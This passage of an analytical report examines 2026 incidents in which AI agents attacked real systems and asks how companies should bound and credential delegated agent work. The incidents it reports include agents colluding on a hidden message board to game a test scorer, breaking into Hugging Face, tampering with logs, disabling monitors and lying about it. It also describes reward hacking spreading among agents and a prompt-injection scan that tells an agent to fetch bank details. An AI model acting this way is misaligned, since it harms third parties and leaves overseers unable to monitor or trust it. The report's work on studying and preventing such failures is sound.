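The misunderstanding explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It has since partly withdrawn that judgement, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

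The change came from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to interpret these results as coming from a real system.

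Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that it pursued the exercise recklessly. The second conclusion is better supported because it rests on what the model did when the evidence changed. It is harder to establish what the model believed, and Anthropic describes its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak.

Of the other two models studied in depth, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The other, an unreleased research model, stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic initially presented this as grounds for cautious optimism, but when researchers reran the episode, the model usually carried on, so the original decision to stop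 may have been luck.

In late July the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and deliberately gave the models internet access. According to rud.is, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real targets in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Because this access was intentional, a connection left open by mistake can't be the whole explanation.

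Newer models seem to do better, though not well. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that said it was in a simulation was right.

None of this looks like an attempt to escape oversight. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid evidence, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. But the biased reasoning could defeat oversight. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the old transcripts, one kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

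### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. In July 2026, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of its research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customer data wasn't affected.

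Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. His organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the week of 7 to 13 July with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI asked for the investigation and set its dates.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

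On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI investigated only after an internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it established that its own agents were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these evaluations, although it already did so in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The evaluations also ran without the safeguards that surround its public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's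 standard instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

### Cheating for a score that didn't depend on it

METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. By the time of the attack, the agents no longer needed to steal the test's answers, because within about four hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. After that, they tried to get past any check the scorer might make on how they had got the answer. This took most of their effort and included an attempt to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

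The effort was pointless because the agents had been reading about the public version of the test, and OpenAI's version didn't check how they reached their answers.

Many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of that difference could arise because agents stuck on hard tasks run for longer and have more opportunity to post. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their surroundings during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

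Anthropic tested a similar explanation. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reports that the model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated companies, and that it misbehaved less before this training. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though it can't show how much of OpenAI's incident came from training.

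The agents also treated one another as sources of authority. One agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its instructions didn't cover a real company, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, describing the message as authorisation. The second agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first, and its approval didn't lead back to any principal in the delegation chain.

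Other agents in the same position refused. Some called what was happening on the message board clearly unethical and left, and at least one acted to stop a transfer of private data. So the conditions OpenAI created didn't force every agent to take part.

### Agents that disabled monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which an agent weakened the monitoring itself (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user that it hadn't removed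 the monitor.

*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) points out that both were routine coding jobs. In both, the agent considered whether it should preserve the monitoring, then decided that its ordinary instructions allowed it to weaken that monitoring. These are the clearest examples of an agent's own choice creating a gap in monitoring.

The agents' reasons for doing this are much less clear. OpenAI suggests the behaviour may be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task after it should have stopped. That fits the first case reasonably well, but the false statement in the second is harder to dismiss as benign. It could be an inaccurate summary of a long job, which models do produce, but an agent trying to hide its actions would have said the same thing. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is building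 tests to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

### Two different causes

To sort these cases by cause, it helps to ask separately why nobody was watching and why the agent acted as it did.

| Case | Why oversight failed | Why the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted jobs | Configuration | Unknown, possibly a mistake |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | A gap between two firms, and little review of transcripts | Reckless pursuit of the exercise |
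| Hugging Face | Configuration, and warnings that didn't reach the right people | Pursuit of a passing score |
| October cases | The agent's choice | Ordinary instructions read too broadly; deeper cause unknown |

In the first three cases, people had left the gap in monitoring and the agent happened to be working there. None of the four cases clearly shows an agent choosing a route because the route was unmonitored. The Hugging Face agents came closest when they tried to alter their logs, but they seem to have been hiding their cheating mainly from an automated scorer that they expected to fail them. Altered logs would mislead a human investigator just as well, whatever the agents intended.

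### Does delegation make agents less careful?

Experiments can run the same job with and without handing work to other agents, and so test whether the handover makes harm more likely. We can't tell this from the incidents, because nobody ran those jobs without the handover.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams, and investigated why teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on.

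In the invoice company, a subagent might notice that a supplier's bank details had changed and leave it to the payment agent to deal with. The payment agent would see an invoice marked as matched and assume somebody had checked it.

More communication, through group chats and mutual criticism, gave inconsistent results. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. This suggests that the agents could often handle the problems, but nobody had clearly given them the job. That is encouraging because assigning a job is easy, although a safety lead can only act on problems that reach it.

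*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads, using 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it.

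Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it, so seeing the example seems to matter more than whether the cheat succeeds. Agents also went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This difference could partly reflect similar agents ending up near each other, but the experiments that controlled what agents saw point to copying.

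This fits the message board in OpenAI's tests, where agents could read about one another's methods. It applies less directly to subagents like Claude Code's, which usually see only their own instructions. Keeping subagents apart may therefore limit copying, but it also makes them less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

The person giving the instructions can become less careful too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

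About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, such as what to report after a roll of two, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were. People seem to find it much easier to ask a machine for profit than to tell it to misreport a roll.

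The researchers also gave instructions in ordinary language to human agents and language models, and the models were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions made the models cheat less often but usually didn't stop them altogether. The models are now old, and a lie about a die roll for a small payment has no obvious victim, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to a company's accounts. The difference between rules and goals is more likely to carry over because it doesn't depend on the model. For example, a finance manager could tell an agent to "get the invoice queue to zero by Friday", which might lead it to approve bad invoices without the manager asking it to.

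Köbis and colleagues studied human principals, so their experiments don't show whether an orchestrator gives its subagents looser instructions when it stands to gain from a dishonest result.

### How far the Enron comparison holds

Like Enron's managers, the Hugging Face agents put their effort into satisfying a test and neglected what the test was supposed to measure. Chewco needed equity of 3%, so Enron arranged something that looked like equity. The agents needed the scorer to accept their answers, so they worked on the scorer. They also produced records that didn't match what had happened, as Enron's managers did when they backdated the Raptor hedges.

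In one of the British institute's test runs, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and then faked an approval that appeared to come from someone else. Enron's vehicles similarly depended on approval from outsiders who weren't really independent.

But the agents' motives were different from those of Enron's managers, who set out to produce a particular accounting result, and several of whom made a lot of money from it. The Hugging Face agents could gain only a score. Anthropic's agents were working on an exercise the company had given them, and the October agents were doing routine programming. Nothing suggests that the subagent behind the deleted jobs was trying to make anything look better than it was.

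Enron's board may be a closer comparison. The directors wanted steadier profits and didn't have to specify how the finance department would get them. Similarly, participants in the *Nature* experiments could move a setting towards profit without telling the machine to lie. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't ask their agents to attack real companies, but they set the agents demanding goals, gave them a lot of time, and didn't watch their methods closely.

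Enron and OpenAI also both had evidence that they didn't get to people who could have stopped the activity. The daily report on the Raptors' shortfall apparently never reached Enron's board, and the leaders handling OpenAI's July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May.

The difference in motive affects which accounting lessons are useful. The rules before 2003 relied on an independent owner with money at stake, and an AI subagent has no money to lose. Looking for whoever profited, as Enron's investigators did, wouldn't have identified the agents responsible for any of these incidents. The later consolidation test has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on bad intentions. A bank that set up a conduit for respectable reasons could still have to consolidate it.

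## When should a subagent or outside service count as part of the agent that uses it?

Under the power-and-economics test, a company should treat a piece of delegated AI work as its own agent's if the company directs the activities that most affect how the work turns out, and also gains from the work or bears the harm if it goes wrong. The company should keep a record of the work that it can review, and someone there should answer for what happened.

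This translation is the report's own inference. FASB wrote its test for balance sheets and doesn't require anyone to apply it to software, so the verdicts below are supported only by the reasoning given for them.

The best evidence of who has power is who writes the instructions, who supplies the credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems), who chooses the tools, and who can stop the work. An unused ability still counts, as it does in accounting. Some abilities are also stronger than others. According to Anthropic, the main agent in Claude Code can send a message to restart a subagent that it stopped, but if the user stopped the subagent, the software rejects the message. The power to stop is broader in *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that can extend themselves, where retiring an agent also retires every agent below it.

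When judging whether a company has a stake in an agent, gains matter more than they usually do in accounting. The company using the invoice agent gains from having its invoices matched, and that is enough to give it a stake under the translated test. If it counted only its own losses, it might decide that it had little at stake, because if the agent leaked a supplier's bank details, most of the harm would fall on the supplier, who has no power over the agent.

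### Three easier verdicts

The subagent that works through the mismatched invoices counts as part of the company's agent. The main agent writes its instructions, and by default the subagent has the same tools and permissions as the main agent. The company benefits from the matched invoices and pays for most mistakes.

The company has power over this subagent even if nobody there decided to create it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five that could start subagents, with different assumptions about who should control that decision. OpenAI's Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, whereas in Claude Code the model can decide. But the company can prevent delegation in either product, even if it never does. The same is true for any further subagents that this one starts.

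Now suppose the agent checks each supplier's registration number against a public register of companies. This plain lookup service does not count as part of the agent. Its operator decides how the register works but has no stake in whether the invoices get paid, and the company using the agent decides what to look up and what to do with the answer. The agent's record should still include the query and the answer.

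Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, because elaborate checks on the delegate can take more resources than a short, predictable and unimportant task is worth. The verdict on the service would change if it returned "pay" or "hold" instead of a number and the agent simply obeyed, because the company would then have handed the decision to the service.

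The nightly job counts as the company's, although it runs on another firm's machines. The company's agent wrote the instructions, the job uses the company's account, and the company can delete it. The host supplies only the computer and the model. The same reasoning applies to both a scheduled routine, which Anthropic defines as starting a new session with an agent, and a background command, which doesn't start an agent. A simple script that pays the wrong supplier is just as much the company's problem.

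The job still counts even though nobody is making decisions at two in the morning. FASB recognises that a company may not need to make decisions about an entity whose founding documents already fix its activities in a way the company accepts. The job also counts if the finance manager doesn't know it exists, though that possibility is a reason to keep a list of scheduled jobs.

### The hard case: another firm's agent

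The agent that reads the forty bad scans is much harder to assign to a firm. The other firm writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and can switch it off, so it seems to have the power. But it might earn 50 cents a page, and an ordinary market fee isn't by itself a stake under the accounting rules, as Deloitte's *4.4 Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees* confirms. The invoice company has the stake, because it will pay the wrong amount if the agent misreads a quantity. On a literal reading of the rules, neither firm has both the power and the stake, so the work would belong to neither.

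That can't be right, because it treats the work as a single activity. The decision to pay based on a reading matters most for wrong payments, and the invoice company makes that decision. It could compare the reading with the purchase order, get a second reading, or have a person look at the scan when the sum is large. It therefore has both power and a stake, and the readings count as part of its own agent's work once they come back.

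Confidentiality depends mostly on what the other firm stores, who can see it and whether the firm passes it on. The invoice company controls only which scans it sends, if any, and the other firm has power over them after that. The other firm also has a stake if it must pay for a leak or if it uses the scans to improve its product. In that case, it should answer for how its agent handles the scans, and the invoice company should answer for choosing that firm and for what it sent.

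If the other firm pays no damages and gets nothing from the scans beyond its fee, the test still assigns the confidentiality risk to nobody. A sensible fix is to assign it to the firm with the power, since only that firm can prevent a leak. This departs from the accounting rule, which requires both power and a stake.

Subcontracting makes this worse. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for trade between agents, gives the example of an agent with authority to book freight up to a certain fee. That agent passes the search to a broker's agent, which passes the booking to a carrier's agent. If the booking fails, it's unclear which of the three should bear the consequences. Under RAILS, both sides sign each handover as a new obligation, and an agent that delegates bears the consequences of its choice of subcontractor and the terms it agreed to. That would stop an agent from escaping blame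 by adding a middleman, and it fits the split verdict on the scans.

### Delegates that can't pay for the harm

Thin equity can't distinguish one subagent from another, because no subagent has any money. But having no money also means that someone else always bears the losses from a subagent's mistakes.

The idea is more useful for outside firms. Suppose a firm charges $20 to read forty notes, and its contract limits its liability to that fee. The firm's agent misreads 1,000 units as 10,000, and at $4 each the company overpays by $36,000. If the supplier won't return the money, the company can recover only $20, so a clause making the firm responsible for accuracy would give the company very little protection.

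*Delegation Accounting*, an undated thought experiment, suggests asking a delegate to post a bond, a sum it loses if it misbehaves. It also shows how hard it can be to set the amount. A gem dealer gives a courier a key to her office. The dealer's expected loss from the key is about $10 if the courier notices only gems, but more than $5,000 if the courier knows what her client list is worth to a competitor. The figures are invented, but moving an agent to a more capable model can likewise increase the harm it might do, even if its permissions stay the same.

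The firm behind the agent has to provide any bond. A bond can cover a loss such as an overpayment. For harm that money can't undo, such as leaked bank details, it's safer to limit what the delegate can access.

### Delegates that are independent only on paper

The closest equivalent of accounting's de facto agents is an outside AI agent that the customer runs in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes suppliers that sell agents as a service, often with engineers who work inside the customer's organisation and adapt the agent to its systems. If such an agent acts under the customer's credentials and instructions and works for nobody else, it should count as the customer's, regardless of how it is labelled in the contract.

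The idea is probably most valuable for subagents that check other subagents' work. An orchestrator might have one subagent match invoices and another review the results. The orchestrator wrote both sets of instructions and can stop either subagent, so this only looks like a separation of duties. The reviewer may still catch honest mistakes, but its approval shouldn't count as independent, any more than Kopper's ownership of Chewco did. As a modest safeguard of this kind, Claude Code puts a header on each subagent's report stating that any claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user.

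But using the same model should not be enough to make agents part of one another. If it were, thousands of unrelated companies would be responsible for one another's work. A shared model is still a good reason to be wary when two firms' agents agree, because they may well make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can repeat across every agent built to the same specification.

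### When the answer should change

A company has to keep its assessment of who controls a VIE up to date. The same duty makes sense for agents, because a delegate's role can change mid-task. A company should reassess whether a delegate counts as part of the agent when the delegate gains a tool or credential, starts delegates of its own, moves to another host or begins running on a different model. Some of these changes happen without notice. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that a company relying on someone else's model is exposed to silent changes in the model's behaviour and in how the supplier handles data.

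With an agent, an unexpected harm is some of the best evidence that the original judgement was wrong, so the accounting rule that losses alone don't cause an entity to be reclassified as a VIE shouldn't carry over. Tomašev and colleagues include failed checks, overspending and an unresponsive delegate among the events that should prompt a change. If the task is important and its effects are hard to undo, they would stop it at once or bring in a person. They also warn that reacting to every small problem could cause a task to be passed repeatedly between mediocre delegates, so a company would need to choose carefully which events trigger a change.

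### Four simpler ways to draw the line

Asking about power and stakes takes judgement. A company could instead follow a simpler rule and oversee everything it runs itself, everything that reaches its sensitive resources, everything within a fixed number of handovers, or everything that could do serious harm.

**By organisation.** Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, sort systems of agents by how much common governance they have. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the others, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The best argument for drawing the line at the organisation is that a company can enforce its rules internally without asking anyone. But this gives the company a reason to send risky work outside, as banks did with their conduits.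 It also fails when each side assumes that the other is watching, as Anthropic and Irregular did with their test environment. Reid and colleagues use their categories to show who can apply a control, not to draw this line, and they say that each agent needs an identifiable party to answer for it.

A company can draw the boundary by resources, overseeing whatever holds its credentials, enters its networks or uses its computing power. The main reason to do so, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposed system for authorising agents, is that it is easier to restrict what agents can reach than everything they might do. The American government already draws a boundary in roughly this way for cloud services. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider seeking federal certification must include in its assessment every resource likely to handle federal customer data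 or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If another firm supplies one of these resources, the provider must explain why it uses that resource and how it limits the possible damage.

The rule can miss an agent that gives orders but has no access itself. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an invoice service in which only a clerk agent can write to the register, but a coordinating agent can choose to call the clerk. A monitor that followed access to the register would see the clerk's entry but could miss the coordinator that asked for it. The rule can also miss a subagent started through unofficial channels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) acknowledges that, in its own design, such a subagent has no delegated credential, so the permission limit doesn't bind it. Systems that check for the credential would reject the subagent, but many systems don't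 check.

**By depth.** Errors and misunderstandings can build up as work passes from one agent to the next. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that each further handover can compress the context, distort permissions and make responsibility harder to reconstruct. A fixed limit on the number of layers is simple, and software can enforce it, but there is no agreed number. By default, Codex allows one layer of subagents and Claude Code allows three. OpenClaw's default is five, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Users can change all three settings, but OpenClaw's maximum is five.

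Depth is also a poor measure of how many subagents an agent uses. If every agent starts five others, three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents, and five layers contain 3,905, unless another limit applies. One orchestrator could also start 500 subagents in turn without going beyond the first layer, and Claude Code sets no limit on the total in a session. A scheduled job starts a fresh session, so its layers count from zero. Depth limits are useful for slowing growth, but they can't show whose work a subagent is doing.

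**Judging by consequence** comes closest to what overseers care about, and it puts their effort where harm would be worst. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter controls when a task is critical or irreversible, so sending a payment would need more oversight than drafting one. But the company predicting the consequences may save money by calling them minor, a problem that also affected banks' estimates of their conduits' losses. Small actions can also add up. If a company reviews only payments above $1,000, an agent could wrongly approve 394 invoices of $900 each, a total of $354,600, without any review.

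Applied to the invoice company, with a depth limit of one layer, the rules give these results.

| Delegate | Organisation | Resources | Depth | Consequence | Power and stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside if its errors could be serious | Inside |
| Other firm's agent | Outside | Inside, since it holds the scans | Inside, but its subcontractor is outside | Inside if its errors could be serious | Inside for payments; the other firm answers for confidentiality |
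| Lookup service | Outside | Outside unless the query contains sensitive data | Unclear, since it isn't an agent | Outside unless a payment depends on it | Outside |
| Nightly job | Inside | Inside | Starts a new count | Inside if its errors could be serious | Inside |

The resource rule comes closest to matching the translated test's results and takes much less judgement to apply, so it makes a good first filter. The translated test is more useful for cases the filter gets wrong and for deciding who should be accountable for the work.

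### Where the accounting parallel fails

Consolidation attributes results to a company but doesn't involve watching how anyone produced them. An accountant can add an entity's debts to its sponsor's without knowing what the entity's managers did each day. But an agent's conduct is often what matters. An agent could copy 300 suppliers' bank details and still report, truthfully, that it had reconciled 394 invoices.

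The best reply is that deciding whose work it is settles who must arrange the monitoring, though that party may be unable to do so. Tomašev and colleagues note that a customer often sees only an outside service's inputs and outputs. If a subcontractor does the work, the customer may have to rely on a signed report from the firm in between, and therefore on that firm's ability to monitor the subcontractor. A company that can't get even such a report may have to keep the work in-house.

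Subagents can also appear in seconds, whereas even a rushed legal entity like Chewco takes days to set up, so nobody could assess each subagent separately. A company could instead set a rule in advance for each type of delegate and include every new one by default, so that somebody has to justify an exception. Good software design makes this easier. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, the coding agent OpenHands sends delegation through the same stream of events as its other actions, so it enters the agent's history automatically. Including everything takes more storage and review time, but the company can choose to read only a sample.

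Accountants can also compare a guarantee with a loan because both are sums of money, whereas there is no agreed way to add an overpayment to a leak of bank details. Any single score for an agent's harm would depend on a hidden judgment about how much privacy is worth. But drawing a boundary doesn't require a total score. FedRAMP treats confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and a likely effect on any one of them is enough to put a resource inside the boundary. This avoids false precision, though people will still disagree about what counts as likely.

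The most serious problem is shared power. *Control and Consolidation (Applying ASC 810)*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, includes a flowchart in which shared power can result in no party consolidating the entity. That may be acceptable for debts, but if two companies jointly ran an agent that pays invoices, and neither monitored it because neither controlled it alone, there would be no record at all.

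Several overseers can watch the same activity, even if accounting would assign it to one company or to none. If two companies consolidated the same $100 million of debt, anyone adding up their accounts would count it twice. Two companies can both record the same agent without that problem, and one may notice what the other missed.

Each party may leave the problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al.) gives some idea of how large this effect can be, at least among agents. It compared single agents with teams of nine at building a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. Telling every programmer in the team that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety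 didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling the programmers to report concerns to the manager.

Teams did better when one programmer was named safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. Across five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, although the effect was uneven on two of them. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points. On a different task, a news recommender, the same Mythos model lost only about 3 points by working in a team, so the size of the problem varies a lot. All the models were Anthropic's, and companies may behave differently from agents. Still, the results suggest that joint overseers should give one party the duty and authority to act, while the others keep watching.

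### Is ordinary management enough?

Spinellis argues that companies don't need a new test because they have long delegated and outsourced work. He describes much of the resistance to AI delegation as a moral panic. In his view, delegating to AI should be judged the same way as delegating to people, by the task, the controls and who remains accountable. Managers remain accountable for the work they delegate.

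His examples show how delegation to people goes wrong. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, effectively controlled both his own trading and the office that processed it, while nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. Boeing gave suppliers so much of the work on its 787 airliner that it struggled to see and fix problems, and the programme ran nearly three years late. Both failures can be explained without a new theory of delegation. An orchestrator that appoints its own reviewer repeats the mistake at Barings, and ordinary separation of duties would catch it.

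Spinellis concedes that agents need tighter technical controls than people do, because they can make thousands of changes before a person makes one, their mistakes can be convincing, and they are less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an absurd instruction. Reid and colleagues similarly think that limited permissions, separate duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers carry over from human organisations, but that deterrents such as dismissal don't, and that escalation to a person may be too slow.

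Ordinary outsourcing practice is probably enough for the lookup service and the document-reading firm, if the company follows it. Somebody chooses the supplier, agrees terms and can ask for evidence. It works less well for the subagent and the nightly job. A manager has to know about a delegate to manage it, and the finance manager who received a two-line summary may not know about either.

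## How can permissions and records follow a task from agent to agent?

To manage a delegate it may not know about, a company needs to limit what the delegate can do and be able to find out afterwards what it did. Ordinary logs, even complete ones, often don't show what a delegate did for a particular job.

Suppose the finance manager gives the invoice agent two jobs: reconciling the invoices, which requires suppliers' bank details, and writing a report on late deliveries, which doesn't. The log then shows six actions: the agent read two purchase orders, a delivery note and one supplier's bank details, edited a spreadsheet, and emailed an outside address. Its account had permission for all six. If the email turns out to contain the bank details, somebody will want to know which job the agent was doing when it read them. The log doesn't record that, and there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide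 six entries between two jobs if each job gets at least one.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that no method can work out from such a log alone how the actions were divided among jobs, because the log would look the same however they were divided. This result is nearly true by definition. The paper's six-event illustration doesn't work, because the two groupings it contrasts are the same, but the general proof doesn't depend on it. In practice, software has to record which job an action belongs to when the action happens.

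Engineers often link log entries by tracing, which gives one number to a request and every call it sets off. But tracing records what triggered a call, not what permitted it. The nightly invoice job starts by itself at two in the morning and gets a new trace, although it exists only because of Tuesday's task. Adding a task number to every entry would help, but a subagent on another system may get its own number, and a retry may get another. A single number also can't show that one task was created under another.

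### How a delegated credential works

A delegated credential is a small signed file that states what an agent may do and who gave it permission. The agent presents the file with its requests, and the recipient can use the digital signature to check who issued the file and whether anyone has altered it since. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a typical design.

The company's system signs the first part of the chain on behalf of a person, listing the tools the agent may use, a spending limit, the number of handovers allowed and an expiry time. An agent that delegates work adds a second part, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and states the purpose of the handover. The recipient sends the whole chain with each request, and the server that holds the data or runs the tool checks every signature and limit before it acts. When the work is done, the agent can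 add a signed note of the cost and a digital fingerprint of the result. That note is only the agent's own report unless somebody else checks and countersigns it.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a similar chain, in which each credential contains a fingerprint of the one before it and the first must come from a human user.

Scope attenuation is the rule that each handover may pass on the same permissions or fewer. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) require the new credential to cover the same action on the same resource as the old one. Its budget and expiry time cannot exceed the old credential's (*b′* ≤ *b* and *e′* ≤ *e*). The number of further handovers allowed must fall each time (*d′* < *d*), so every chain eventually ends. Prakash's version lets one credential cover several tools, and the recipient can get any subset of them.

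Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software checks a chain of credentials by working back from the latest to the original. At each handover, it confirms the signature, compares the limits with those earlier in the chain, and looks for a revocation. It repeats these checks for every request because a chain can become invalid between requests.

Some schemes build the narrowing rule into the credential, while others check it only when a request arrives, according to *InterSAGE* (2026). The second approach depends on every server performing the check.

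Attenuation only prevents an agent from passing on more permissions than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that even where cryptography enforces this limit, a language model may choose which permissions to pass on. A careless orchestrator could therefore give every subagent all of its own permissions without breaking the rule.

### Kinds of delegation

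That would be full delegation, in which the recipient can do anything the delegator can. Claude Code's default settings come close to this. *Overlaying Governance* defines several narrower kinds, which a company can combine:

- Scoped delegation covers only chosen actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation works only while some condition holds, such as the agent running inside the company's network.
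- Time-limited delegation is conditional on the date or time.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits further handovers. A limit of zero means the recipient can't delegate at all, and a limit of one allows a single further handover.
- Group delegation needs approval from several people, such as two managers out of three.

### Three credentials for the invoices

Suppose that at 9:10 the main agent starts a subagent for the mismatched invoices, and at 9:20 the subagent sends the forty bad scans to the other firm's agent. The chain might look like this.

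| | Main agent | Subagent | Document-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The company's system, for the finance manager | Main agent | Subagent |
| May read | Invoices, orders, delivery notes and suppliers' bank details | Mismatched invoices, with their orders and delivery notes | Forty named delivery notes |
| May change | Invoice status and payment approvals | Invoice status | Nothing |
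| Limit on outside fees | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expires | 10:00 | 9:45 | 9:30 |

One of the scans contains an instruction, in small print, for any software that reads it to fetch the supplier's bank details. Attacks that hide instructions in material an agent will read are called prompt injection. The document-reading agent follows the instruction and requests the details from the company's server at 9:22.

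The server finds that all three signatures are genuine, nobody has revoked anything, and the credential has eight minutes left. It then checks the permissions. The main agent is allowed to read bank details, but it didn't pass that permission to the subagent, so the subagent couldn't pass it on either. The server refuses the request. If the subagent had written "bank details" into the third credential anyway, that credential would have failed the check.

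*Overlaying Governance* describes a similar attack, in which a design document contains instructions for a document-reading agent to push code into production. The agent can still be fooled, but it only has permission to view documents.

A refusal is also a useful warning. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, each refusal cuts the agent's trust score by 30%. Three in a row lower the score from 0.8 to about 0.27, and below 0.3 the system revokes all the agent's permissions.

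Prakash treats each spending limit as a ceiling on one credential, not a running total, so other software has to track the total. The main agent could start ten subagents with $30 each, and every credential would pass, even though together they allow $300 of spending against a limit of $40.

### Expiry and revocation

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen or mistaken credential. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Their system also rejects the payment if the recipient's name came only from an untrusted source, such as a document the agent read.

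Prakash's first version relies mainly on credentials that expire in under an hour, and makes a revocation list optional. This is simple, but if a company has no such list and spots a mistake at 9:12, it may have to wait until 9:45 for the subagent's credential to expire. An agent that can make a payment every few seconds could make hundreds in that time.

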